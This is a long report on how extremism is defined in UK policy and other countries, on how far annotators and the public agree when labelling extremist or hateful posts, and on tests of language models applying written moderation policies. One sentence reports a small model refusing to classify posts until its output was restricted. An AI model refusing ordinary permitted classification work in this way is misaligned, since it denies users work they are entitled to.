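In March 2024 the government replaced its earlier wording. Under the UK Government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* (2024), extremism means the "promotion or advancement" of an ideology that is "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" and has at least one of three aims:

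1. to negate or destroy other people's fundamental rights and freedoms;
2. to undermine, overturn or replace Britain's system of parliamentary democracy and democratic rights;
3. to intentionally create a "permissive environment" in which others can do either of these things.

The government wrote this definition for officials who decide which organisations to meet and fund, not as a specification for software. But it comes with notes, examples and a number, so it is a good test of how precise a carefully drafted definition can be. Its logical structure is easy to program, since a case must involve promotion, an ideology of the specified kind and one of the listed aims. The difficulty is in the wording of those three elements.

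| Phrase | What the government's notes add | What a programmer would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "promotion or advancement" | Simply holding a belief does not count | Whether sharing a speech without comment promotes it |
| "ideology" | Any set of social, political or religious ideas that contributes to a worldview | Which ideology, if any, a short post expresses |
| "based on" | Nothing | Whether to judge a movement by its founding texts, its leaders or its ordinary members |
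| "intolerance" | An "actively repressive approach", beyond strong dislike | Whether a call to ban a religious practice is repressive |
| "fundamental rights and freedoms" | In particular those in the Human Rights Act | What to do when one person's right conflicts with another's |
| "undermine" | Examples, including infiltrating institutions and setting up parallel systems of government | When an attack on judges or election officials goes beyond criticism |
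| "permissive environment" | Examples, including "uncritical" platforms and "consistent association" with extremists | How much criticism a host must offer, and how many meetings are consistent |
| "aims" and "intentionally" | Officials should identify intention first, then look for a pattern | Which words or actions are enough to show an aim |
| "3 or more instances" in six months | Officials should apply the number flexibly | What counts as one instance, and when to ignore the number |

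Critics concentrated on the second and third aims. Ruth Ehrlich of the civil liberties group Liberty told the committee that "undermine" could include strongly worded criticism of government policy, and that she didn't know what a permissive environment was, though she found the first aim much clearer. Khan answered that nobody should read the aims in isolation, because the person must also be promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance. That requirement protects ordinary critics of the government, but it offers less protection to critics whose ideology is itself in dispute, and an extremism filter would have to deal with many of those.

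The notes list a dozen kinds of behaviour that may indicate extremism, including justifying violence against a group to dissuade its members from using their rights, and giving an uncritical platform to people who have done so. This list looks more like instructions, but a programmer couldn't use it as a rule. The government calls it "indicative and not exhaustive", so a person can be an extremist without doing anything on it. The government also warns that people who are not extremists may behave in "superficially similar" ways, so a match with the list doesn't establish that someone is an extremist.

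The grammar is also ambiguous, so careful readers could disagree about what the definition covers. One listed behaviour is justifying violence towards public officials, including the armed forces, "in order to dissuade them" from carrying out their duties. A person who writes that the IRA were right to use violence is justifying attacks that were meant, among other things, to drive British soldiers out. The post matches if "in order to dissuade them" describes the purpose of the violence. If the phrase describes the purpose of the person justifying it, a remark about history made decades later does not match.

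A larger conflict exists between the exemptions and the definition's purpose. The government wanted a definition that reached beyond the criminal law because, it observes, most extremist material is legal. Yet it also says that lawful expression of one's beliefs is not extremism. Taken literally, this would exempt most of the material that the definition exists to cover. Walker makes a similar complaint about how the monarchy is treated. The notes describe British democracy as including a constitutional monarch, so the government has to add that parties may seek constitutional change by democratic means, or anyone who wanted a republic would be under suspicion.

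The best reply relies on Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bars people from using their rights to destroy the rights of others. Khan and Rowley drew on it, and Khan says it sets the bar "incredibly high". On this reading, the right to free speech does not protect a neo-Nazi campaign for a racial dictatorship, even if no statute forbids it. The exemption then makes sense, but to apply it somebody must first decide whether the speaker means to destroy other people's rights, which the definition was supposed to settle.

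### Intention and the count of three

Officials are told to look for intention first. If the intention is unclear, they investigate whether the behaviour forms a pattern, which a footnote describes as typically at least three instances of extreme behaviour within six months, aligned with one or more of the aims.

Counting to three is the only step here that a computer could do perfectly, and it comes after the difficult step of judging whether each instance is extreme. The yardstick also doesn't define an instance, so three posts in ten minutes about the same news story might count as three or one. And it applies to a person or organisation, whereas a filter often has a single post to judge. A platform could count across an account's history, but it would then be deciding whether to trust the author as well as whether to remove the post.

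Walker argues that the yardstick treats intention as an objective fact, so officials may infer it from behaviour and reject a person's sincere denial. Courts also routinely infer intention from conduct, but they hear the accused first. The 2024 scheme had no hearing or appeal of its own, so people could only complain to an ombudsman or seek an expensive judicial review.

A case arose on the day of the announcement involving Frank Hester, a major donor to the Conservative Party, who had said that looking at the Black MP Diane Abbott made one "want to hate all black women" and that she "should be shot". Michael Gove, the minister responsible for the definition, called the remarks "clearly racist" but did not name Hester as an extremist. Walker suggests, somewhat sarcastically, that this may have been because there had not been three strikes. A filter that assessed a post of these remarks on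 its own might remove it as a threat, while one that applied the three-strikes yardstick would leave it up until there had been two more strikes.

Gove named five organisations as causes for concern under the definition, two of which he described as far-right and three as Islamist. All five rejected the description. Officials were to refuse contact on grounds of extremism only with people and groups on a published list based on the definition. That list had not appeared when Walker wrote that April.

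### The definition since 2024

The Labour government elected in July 2024 considered basing policy on behaviours instead of "ideologies of concern". An internal Home Office review proposed the change, according to *Extremely Confused*, a report by the think tank Policy Exchange, which obtained the review in January 2025. The behaviours included violence against women, spreading conspiracy theories and a fascination with gore, though the reviewers admitted that many people who show them are not extremists. This approach would have avoided singling out ideologies but produced a great many false positives. Heale, a political journalist at The Spectator, reported that ministers rejected the recommendations after the leak.

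The UK Government kept the 2024 definition instead. In March 2026 it restated the definition in *Protecting What Matters*, a plan for social cohesion, and complained that its predecessors had not properly embedded it. Steve Reed (2026), the communities secretary, told Parliament that the government would embed the definition across departments and work closely with partners such as the police. The plan includes new training, presumably because the text alone had not produced a consistent understanding. It also gives the definition a wider role than in 2024, when Rozenberg, a legal commentator, described it to the committee as guidance on which organisations the government deals with.

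A paper leaked in November 2026 gave some idea of how officials use the 2024 definition. The journalist Steven Edginton obtained the paper, on "Christian extremism", from a Home Office research unit that supports Prevent. Christian Today's *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs*, which relies on Edginton's account, says the paper draws on the definition. The paper associates the ideology with a belief that immigration and multiculturalism threaten Christianity, and with opposition to liberal views of sexuality and gender, as well as with antisemitism and white supremacy. The unit also wrote that Christian nationalism "is not intrinsically extremist", but could become so through support for overthrowing liberal democracy, or through justifying or threatening violence.

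A lawyer for Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal group, called the paper a sign of anti-Christian bias and asked why anyone had written it, given that the unit considered the threat of violence low. In the reported passages, officials do distinguish traditional beliefs from extremism. The list of associated beliefs becomes dangerous if someone uses it as a test for extremism. Most extremists of a given kind may worry about immigration, but so do millions of other people, so a filter that flagged this worry would mostly flag people who aren't extremists.

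### Lists and indicators in other countries

Russia's 2002 law on extremist activity lists activities instead of giving a general definition. Anderson quotes a description of it as "extremely heterogeneous", since it mixes violent acts with peaceful ones. One entry is propaganda that people are superior or inferior because of their religion or certain other characteristics. Read broadly, that could cover a preacher who teaches that only believers are saved. Another is knowingly and falsely accusing an official in public of extremist activity, so a critic who calls officials extremist risks breaking the law. Listing activities makes a rule easier to apply only if each item is clear, and it doesn't make the choice of items fair.

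The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly criticised Russia's use of this law. In 2018 it found that a border search of a journalist had violated his privacy, partly because the definition of extremism was so vague. In 2019 it expressed concern about the British police's "loosely defined notion" of domestic extremism. But it dismissed an objection to Russia's ban on the Islamist group Hizb ut-Tahrir, after considering the group's antisemitic and pro-violence statements and its plans for a state without political freedoms. The judges could recognise a movement hostile to democracy from a detailed record, even though they distrusted general definitions.

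Ben Emmerson, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, noted in 2016 that states had no generally accepted definition of violent extremism. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, who later held the same post, argued in 2020 that extremism as a category of criminal law is incompatible with the principle that people must be able to know what the law forbids.

In September 2025 President Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. He listed anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity among the common threads behind such violence, along with hostility towards people who hold traditional views on family, religion and morality. The leaked British paper associates one kind of extremism with hostility to liberal views on some of the same subjects. Each government may have been describing real groups, but a filter that took its indicators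 from either document would tend to flag ordinary supporters of the other side, and neither list would give it neutral wording.

Germany relies more heavily on evidence about particular organisations. In May 2025, its domestic intelligence service classified the party Alternative for Germany (AfD) as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation, based on a report of about 1,100 pages. The service objected mainly to the party's ethnic conception of the German people. The AfD went to court, and within a week the service suspended the classification while the judges considered the party's urgent application. Few moderators will have this much evidence, and even with it the service had to defend its conclusion in court.

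### Guidance, punishment and filters

Several critics of extremism laws still see a use for a loose definition. Anderson thought the 2011 wording "manifestly unsuitable" for criminal or coercive sanctions, but a principled guide for schools, prisons and regulators that have a duty to defend liberal values. *Redefining Extremism* (2024), from the Royal United Services Institute, a security think tank, adds that working definitions adapted to local circumstances help the institute's researchers decide whom a prevention programme should reach. A government also has to choose its partners somehow. Wrongly declining a meeting does less harm than wrongly imprisoning someone, and the government can agree to meet later.

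Guidance can be hard to distinguish from punishment. Rozenberg told the committee that the government's description would be "a label around their neck", because news organisations would repeat it. George Galloway, then an MP, said that a person branded an extremist might struggle to get a bank account. Walker thinks the government could protect its money with less unintended harm by adding conditions to its grants, for example that applicants must not express hatred towards communities in breach of equality law. The government would then judge applicants' conduct rather than their ideology.

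Removing a post is more serious than declining a meeting but less serious than punishing a speaker. The author stays free and can often publish elsewhere, so a platform can reasonably tolerate more vagueness than a criminal court. ISD (2024), a research organisation that studies extremism, gave the 2024 definition a qualified welcome but wanted it framed in absolute terms, not "in relation to a movable mainstream". A platform has even more reason to prefer absolute terms, because it applies one rulebook in many countries with different mainstreams. An official might also consider only a few organisations in a month, while a filter applies its definition to millions of posts, and most of their authors will never get a hearing.

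The drafting record is therefore strong evidence that different people won't apply a general definition of extremism the same way without further guidance. It is much weaker evidence against filters with narrower rules. Walker himself considers the definition of terrorism in Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 workable and steady after thousands of arrests, searches and prosecutions. Platforms can also add hundreds of examples to a rule and revise it every month, which a legislature can't easily do. None of the British drafters measured whether trained readers with such examples would agree.

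## How far people agree: labelling experiments and opinion surveys

Researchers who train software to recognise hateful or extremist posts often ask several people to label the same posts, so they can measure how far people agree, which the British drafters didn't do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive instructions for these annotators. Annotators following descriptive instructions give their own opinions, as they would in a survey. Those following prescriptive instructions set their opinions aside and apply one written reading of the category. A company that wants software to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels.

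Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The group asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" reached a kappa of only 0.20. The group given only a short definition of hate speech reached 0.15 and disagreed about much the same posts as the first group, so people given a short definition apparently fall back on their own views. The group given detailed guidelines reached 0.78.

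This suggests that a long rulebook can specify a filter better than a sentence or two can. Even with the guidelines, two annotators gave different answers about 6% of the time. Röttger and colleagues think some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because guidelines always have gaps that annotators have to fill with their own judgement.

### A dataset of radical posts

Extremism may be harder to label than hate speech. Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, describe COUNTER, a collection of about 7,800 posts in English, French and Arabic from sources such as Facebook, Twitter, Telegram and 4chan. Far-right posts dominate the English and French parts and jihadist posts the Arabic part. A contractor with experience in the field searched for the posts by keyword and labelled them under fixed guidelines, placing each at one of six levels of radicalisation:

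1. no radicalisation;
2. expressing radical views, which includes approving of radical actions;
3. using radical propaganda;
4. association with a radical group;
5. dehumanising people outside the ideology;
6. calling for violent action against others, which includes endorsing violence.

The contractor also rated how strongly each post called for action, on a five-level scale from "negative" to "very high".

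Two trained linguists then relabelled 2,624 of the French posts and 921 of the English ones. Riabi and colleagues gave them the contractor's description of the task but left out detail so that they would use their own judgement. The table shows kappa for each pair of judges and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges, for all three.

| Who is compared | French: radicalisation | French: call for action | English: radicalisation | English: call for action |
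|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two linguists | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Linguist 1 and contractor | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Linguist 2 and contractor | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The English figures are very low, but overlap between the levels probably causes some of the disagreement. Sharing a group's video counts as using propaganda (level 3), but the definition of association with a group (level 4) also mentions sharing its propaganda. "The IRA were right to use violence" fits level 2 because it approves of a radical action, and level 6 because it endorses violence. Standard kappa also counts a disagreement between neighbouring levels the same as one between opposite ends of the scale. These figures may therefore understate how often the three judges agreed on whether a post was radical at all.

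The linguists were native French speakers fluent in English, and they found the English posts much cruder and more violent than the French ones. Posts may be harder to rank when most of them are abusive. The linguists agreed more on English posts that a language model had written in the voices of invented extremists, with a kappa of 0.51 for radicalisation and 0.40 for calls to action. They noticed that these posts sometimes relied heavily on stereotyped keywords, so tests on artificial posts may make the task look easier than it is.

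In both languages, all three judges agreed less about calls for action than about radicalisation, even though direct incitement may seem the clearest case of extremism. They had to grade how strongly a post urged people to act, and many posts presumably hint at action without demanding it. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) shows a similar pattern with narrower categories. Two annotators labelled 100 items for each kind of hostility and reached a kappa of 0.82 for dehumanisation, 0.50 for "action orientation" (despite 93% raw agreement) and 0.43 for scapegoating. Replacing "extremism" with narrower concepts seems to work well when the evidence is in the wording, as when a writer compares people to vermin, and less well when the reader has to infer what the writer is blaming someone for.

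### What a classifier learns from disputed labels

If a classifier learned to copy one of the linguists perfectly, its kappa on English calls for action would be 1 against her labels and 0.17 against her colleague's. The same software would therefore look perfect or nearly useless, depending on whose labels were used to test it.

Riabi and colleagues ran a real version of this test on the French posts. They measured performance with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each level and averages the results across levels. A classifier trained on the contractor's labels for calls to action scored 66 out of 100 on other posts the contractor had labelled. The same classifier scored 53 when the correct answer was instead the label most of the three judges had chosen, and 50 when a statistical model estimated the answer by giving more weight to judges who seemed reliable.

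The classifier trained and tested on majority labels scored only 57, so the contractor's labels were easier to learn. Riabi and colleagues suggest that the contractor read the posts more uniformly and perhaps more strictly. But they had little information about how the contractor had worked, and a high score doesn't show whether a uniform reading is a good one. Some of the majority labels were also arbitrary, because when the three judges chose three different levels, the researchers picked one at random and used it as the correct label.

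### Who disagrees with whom

Low agreement can result from carelessness, ambiguous posts or real differences of opinion. For *POLAR* (2025), Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues had annotators label whether more than 110,000 posts in 22 languages expressed polarisation, meaning sharp division and hostility between groups. This category is broader than extremism but raises similar problems. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.39 in English, 0.26 in Spanish and 0.83 in Khmer. The German figure of 0.10 is very low, though it isn't strictly comparable because it uses a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

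Naseem and colleagues trained the native speakers who labelled some of the languages, and for the others kept only crowd workers with a record of high agreement. They interpret much of the remaining disagreement as a sign of cultural and political complexity. In one post, the writer joked about getting a tan in Bodrum, a Turkish resort, and not having to queue at the hospital. Although the joke was obscure, all three annotators had the background to recognise it as a dig at privileges that immigrants supposedly enjoy, and they labelled it polarised. They split over a post that asked whether new citizens should have to wait ten years to vote. That question was easy to understand, so they presumably disagreed about whether it was hostile or a legitimate proposal.

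Röttger and colleagues review the early research on patterns in such disagreements. It began around 2016 with a comparison of feminist activists and ordinary crowd workers. Later studies found that annotators who weren't Black were more likely to call African American English toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to call random comments toxic. Most of the datasets had too few annotators per post to represent any group well. One team recruited 641 annotators but could show them only 15 posts.

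Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, try to separate the disagreement explained by demographic groups from the rest. They look for comments whose ratings cluster around two different values. If women rate a comment as very toxic and men rate it as harmless, the ratings have two peaks overall but only one within each sex, so gender accounts for the split. Across four datasets on toxicity and hate speech, they linked splits to ethnicity in three and to gender in at least two. On some questions the effect was larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious annotators.

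Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also grouped the annotators of each comment in every possible way, or in 1,000 random ways where there were too many combinations. Some comments stayed split under every grouping tried. They call this "inherent" polarisation, but it appeared only in the two datasets with about five annotators per comment. In the other two, where dozens of people had rated each item, some grouping always accounted for the split. Those two datasets also contained less divisive material, so the comparison can't establish whether more annotators would have explained the remaining splits.

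They estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough to attribute disagreement to groups fairly reliably. Datasets on extremism have far fewer. COUNTER has at most three judges, and its relabelling took 12 person-months and cost €72,000. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' in-group language, used one expert per dataset and acknowledges that defining extremism is subjective. With so few annotators, we can't tell whether left-wing and right-wing annotators label extremism differently. One of COUNTER's two linguists described her politics as left-wing, and the dataset records no political view for the other.

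### Agreement within one team

Prescriptive guidelines deal with these differences by requiring everyone to use the same reading. Consistent answers don't show that the reading is right, just as consistent enforcement of a ban on the letters "IRA" wouldn't show that the ban is right.

*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to alert security analysts. The researchers work for QinetiQ, a British defence company, and did the research around 2020. Three members of one team sorted 839 quotations from 48 people into "centrist", "extremist" and "terrorist", each working alone with written definitions. An extremist was defined as "someone with vocal opposition to fundamental values including democracy", which is close to the British government's 2011 wording. The researchers merged the three members' answers into a single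 label for each quotation and did not report how often the three had agreed.

A classifier trained on these labels detected 97% of the terrorist quotations, though there were only 28 of them. It detected 81% of the extremist quotations when it only had to distinguish them from centrist ones. When it had to choose among all three categories, it detected 47% of the extremist quotations and labelled another 43% terrorist. The 81% measures how well software can reproduce the line three colleagues drew between centrist and extremist. Another team might have drawn the line elsewhere and trained a classifier that scored just as well.

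The definitions also describe kinds of people, whereas the raters saw anonymous sentences. Lane and colleagues later classified the speakers as well, and 22% of the quotations from those they called terrorists had the label "centrist". Terrorists also say ordinary things, so those labels may be accurate, but even accurate labels for sentences may be poor guides to the speakers.

Agreement within a team may also fall when somebody new joins. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators reached an exact agreement of 0.62 on whether posts contained stigma. When a newcomer worked with two experienced annotators in the next round, agreement fell to 0.39. The newcomer saw stigma in 67% of the items, and the other two in 30% and 25%. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) asked annotators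 to find political arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Under the same guidelines, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75, depending mainly on who was on the team. Neither task concerns extremism, but both results fit Wittgenstein's point about shared training. A platform that publishes its guidelines shouldn't expect outsiders to reach the same decisions without training.

### What the public would remove

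Surveys ask people what a platform should do with a post, not whether the post belongs to a category. Most have covered hate speech or misinformation rather than extremism, but their samples are far larger and more varied than those in the labelling studies.

In 2019, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed 2,622 Germans and Americans eight invented posts each (*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, 2025). The severity of the posts affected people's responses most. Only 2% of Americans and 5% of Germans found "Women are just different from men" very or extremely hateful, compared with 83% and 87% for "Women should be killed". Few respondents wanted permanent bans, dismissal from a job or prison, even for the worst posts. Reading the posts also made people less tolerant of extreme opinions, at least briefly, which suggests that moderators' standards may change as they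 work.

Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) ran a larger survey for *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*. They showed 13,475 people in ten countries a deliberately unambiguous post that called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment. Of these people, 72.4% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, 21.1% preferred a warning label or reduced visibility, and 6.9% would have done nothing. It made little difference whether the post attacked someone's ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Support for removal or suspension was lower in the United States and higher in France, Brazil and South Africa. In most countries it was lower among people on the right, and in every country it was higher among people who put preventing harm before free speech. The University of Oxford's 2025 announcement of the survey, *Majority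 support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*, reported that most people in the United States also want platforms to restrict physical threats and defamation.

Although 72% is a large majority in an opinion poll, it is a low level of agreement for a specification. Two respondents picked at random would agree on whether to take the post down or suspend its author about 60% of the time (0.724² + 0.276²), compared with 50% if they each tossed a coin. The respondents had no rulebook, so this figure doesn't measure how often trained moderators would agree. It shows that people need a rulebook to agree reliably, even on a post chosen because it was so clearly hateful.

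*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from late 2021 in which 2,564 Americans each judged 16 invented cases. Respondents chose to remove the posts in 71% of cases about Holocaust denial, 69% about election denial, 66% about opposition to vaccines and 58% about climate change denial. Holocaust denial was the only topic on which most Republicans, most Democrats and most independents all chose removal. If the misinformation had led to severe harm, the chance of removal rose by 9 percentage points. A previous offence raised the chance of removal by only 4 points but the chance of suspending the account by 17. Like the British officials who count instances of extreme behaviour, these respondents treated a pattern as evidence about the person more than about the post.

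The gap between the parties may exist because they disagree about what is false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) tested this in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* by telling 1,120 Democrats and Republicans that fact-checkers had found certain headlines false. Democrats would have removed the headlines 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. Republicans called removal censorship 65% of the time, and Democrats 29%. Even among people who accepted that the headlines were false, Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want them removed. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a platform should remove falsehoods at all.

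Democrats and Republicans agree more about which hate speech is worst than about how much to remove. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 3,357 Americans in December 2023, soon after the Israel–Hamas war began, about posts that attacked Black people, Jews, Palestinians or white people. Members of both parties were more willing to remove attacks on Black people and Jews than attacks on white people, and both removed more as the language became more severe. The main exception to this agreement was that Democrats, but not Republicans, protected Palestinians more than white people. Democrats were generally 10 to 20 points more willing to act than Republicans, whoever the target was.

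Respondents underestimated how much they agreed with the other party. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on white people and underestimated how often they would remove attacks on the other three groups. Republicans underestimated how willing Democrats were to remove attacks on white people and, by a wide margin, attacks on Jews. The disagreement over whom to protect may therefore be smaller than it appears in political arguments about moderation.

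These experiments conflict on whether ordinary people would apply a rule evenly to both parties. Studies by Solomon and colleagues and by Kozyreva and colleagues found that respondents were generally no harsher on posts from the other party. But Munzert and colleagues found some favouritism towards people's own political camp in their German and American samples. In the headline experiment by Appel and colleagues, Democrats would have removed 75% of false headlines that suited Republicans and 64% of those that suited Democrats, while Republicans treated both kinds alike. The results may differ because Solomon's and Kozyreva's teams varied the party of the person posting, whereas Appel's varied which side the content helped. People may find it easier to ignore a party label than whether a claim helps their own side.

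The surveys and the labelling studies both find most agreement on the worst posts, but they also show that people can agree on a label and still disagree about what to do. Two annotators identified dehumanising language with a kappa of 0.82, yet dehumanising posts produced the largest gap between the parties in Solomon's experiment, with Democrats 24.9 points more likely to remove them. Detailed guidelines can help moderators recognise dehumanisation consistently, but someone still has to decide whether to remove it. Even if a platform writes a removal rule that names no party and applies it to both sides in the same way, the amount it removes will be closer to one party's preference than to the other's.

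## Tests of AI models that apply a written policy

A platform can avoid much of the disagreement between moderators by using the same language model to judge every post. In an approach called policy-as-prompt, the platform puts its written policy into the model's prompt, the text that instructs it. Palla and colleagues point out that the platform can then change a rule by editing the text, without labeling new data or retraining the model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that takes a developer's written policy and returns a decision with an explanation.

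The method seems to remove the specification problem. The instructions are in plain language, and nobody has to turn a word like "undermine" into code, because the model has already learned how people use it. The filter can also be run, with minor exceptions. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) reports that a small model, Mistral 7B, often refused to classify posts until the researchers restricted its output to the permitted answers.

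Anyone with the same prompt and model can run much the same filter. But if another model gives different answers to the same prompt, the prompt did not determine those answers, and the real specification is the prompt plus one particular model. Researchers can test for this by running the same prompt on different models.

### Three definitions and four models

Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, asked four models to apply definitions of extremism to 200,000 random documents from Dolma, an open collection of English text that developers use to train language models. They wanted to estimate how much extremist writing goes into that training. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether each document met a definition, ignoring its source and author.

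The researchers used lightly adapted versions of Berger's definition, Schmid's definition and the British government's 2024 definition. A further prompt contained all three and asked whether the document met any of them. The table shows how many documents each model flagged and, in brackets, how many of those another model, GPT-4o mini, also judged extremist when it rechecked them.

| Model | Berger | Schmid | British | Any of the three |
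|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

Changing the model usually affected the number of documents flagged more than changing the definition did. Under the British definition, Llama 3.3 flagged three times as many documents as Gemma 4. Gemma 4 flagged about one and a half times as many documents under the broadest definition as under the narrowest. That ratio was highest for Llama, at 2.3.

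Including Llama exaggerates the contrast, and Nikolaev and Mattheis considered its answers too inconsistent to rely on. Among the other three models, the highest count was 2.7 times the lowest for the British definition and 3.3 times for Schmid's, but only 1.2 times for Berger's. The broadest definition also varied by model. Berger's produced the most flags with three of the four models and the fewest with Qwen 2.5.

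Two definitions can produce similar counts while flagging different documents, so the overlaps matter too. Gemma 4 flagged 246 documents under Schmid's definition, the British one or both, and 154 of them (63%) under both. Among the documents that GPT-4o mini confirmed, the overlap was 135 out of 172 (78%). Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that the two definitions are almost equivalent in practice, although one lists character traits and the other lists aims. Berger's definition overlapped less with the British one, at 153 documents out of 343.

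They do not report how many documents each pair of models both flagged, but the counts limit how much the models could have agreed. Even if Llama had flagged all 195 documents that Gemma 4 flagged under the British definition, the two models would still disagree about the other 392 on Llama's list. They would give the same answer for 99.8% of the 200,000 documents, but kappa could be no higher than 0.50, because almost all of that agreement is about documents that neither flagged. For Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, the maximum is 0.76. The actual kappas are probably lower, since one model's list is unlikely to have contained all of another's.

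### Whether the models followed the definitions

The prompt with all three definitions tests whether a model is logically consistent, and failures are mistakes under any view of what extremism is. A document that meets Berger's definition meets at least one of the three, so a model that flags it under Berger's definition should also flag it under the combined prompt. Llama did this for only 906 of the 1,356 documents it had flagged under Berger's definition, Gemma 4 for 232 of 301, and Qwen 2.5, the most consistent, for 359 of 373.

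Qwen 2.5 was consistent, but GPT-4o mini rejected more than half of the documents Qwen had flagged under the British definition. Nikolaev and Mattheis suspect that Qwen applies its own stable criteria, which don't quite match the wording it was given. That would also help explain why two very different definitions picked out many of the same documents. The models may rely largely on what they have learned about extremism and use the definition only to adjust it.

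The recheck by GPT-4o mini brought the counts much closer together. Under the British definition, the range narrowed from 195–587 to 150–225. Some of this convergence was inevitable because the same model approved every document left on the four lists, and a different checker might have approved others. The closer counts therefore don't by themselves show that a second check makes the filter reproducible. GPT-4o mini also used only the combined prompt, so it did not check whether a document met the British definition in particular. It did not see any document that the other models had passed over, so Nikolaev and Mattheis treat their estimate of how much extremist text Dolma contains as a minimum.

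Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, then read 30 documents closely, ten for each definition. Gemma 4 had flagged all of them and GPT-4o mini had confirmed them, but Mattheis classed only ten as extremist: five from the British definition's set, three from Schmid's and two from Berger's. Another six contained hate speech without an extremist narrative. Four were news reports about extremism or terrorism, four were violent or fiercely partisan without being extremist, and four were political discussions from outside the West that Mattheis couldn't judge without more context. Of the remaining two, one argued against extremism and the other presented extreme ideas in a form meant to make them seem normal, as borderline content often does.

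These results don't mean that the models misapplied the definitions in two cases out of three, because Mattheis used different criteria from those in the prompts: known extremist narratives, promotion of extremist figures and extremist conspiracy theories. The adapted version of Berger's definition counts verbal attacks on an out-group as hostile acts, so some of the four hate-speech documents flagged under it may meet it. In those cases the definition is broader than the expert's concept, and a better model would flag them too. Flagging the news reports is harder to justify, because a journalist who reports an attack isn't promoting the ideology behind it.

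One expert reading 30 documents can give only a rough error rate. The ten extremist texts were also a narrow selection, since nine were right-wing and none was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may have kept jihadist writing out of Dolma's web pages by removing material from listed terrorist groups.

The experiment is a hard test of policy-as-prompt in some respects. The four models were mid-sized and compressed to run on one or two graphics processors, and some documents were about four pages long. More importantly, the models received only a definition of a few sentences, without the government's notes or any examples. People given only a short definition of hate speech also agreed poorly, and did much better with detailed guidelines.

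### Longer rules

Majumdar and colleagues tested how much detail helps by giving models prompts with shorter and longer versions of Bluesky's policy. The shortest prompt contained only the 242-word label descriptions. Others added 1,574 words on the principles behind the policy, 1,198 words of detailed rules and exceptions, or both. On a random sample of posts, the detailed rules roughly halved the share that models flagged and brought it closer to the share that human annotators considered unsafe.

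The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, which gives an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's own filter had perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.22, because F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A platform that cares more about wrongful removals than missed violations might still prefer that filter.

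The models did better on a set of posts that Bluesky had left up but that resembled posts it had moderated. Human annotators judged 35% of these unsafe. Gemini 3.5 found 87% of the unsafe posts, and 80% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. This is good evidence that a language model can apply a 3,000-word policy to real posts and catch many violations that a deployed filter misses. Results still depended on the model. With the same full policy, Gemma 4 had an F1 of 0.52 on the random sample, while GPT-5.6 had 0.41.

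The result is less informative about extremism, because most of Bluesky's labels aren't political and the detailed rules cover only the labels that software from the company Hive applies automatically. Human moderators apply the labels closest to extremism, "intolerance" and "threat", and Bluesky does not publish the rules they use. Detailed rules might help less with those labels, because intolerance, unlike nudity in a picture, often depends on what the writer meant.

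Adding detail also doesn't help every model in the same way. Melis and colleagues collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research, platform policies, official documents and chatbots, and divided them into 14 elements, such as the target of the speech, its possible consequences and whether it can be implicit. They built definitions from these elements and tested them with three small models on three datasets. With more detailed definitions, models sometimes missed fewer hateful posts and sometimes flagged fewer innocent ones, but the effect varied between models. A drafter who improves a definition by testing it on one model may therefore make it worse for another.

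### Different uses of the same rules

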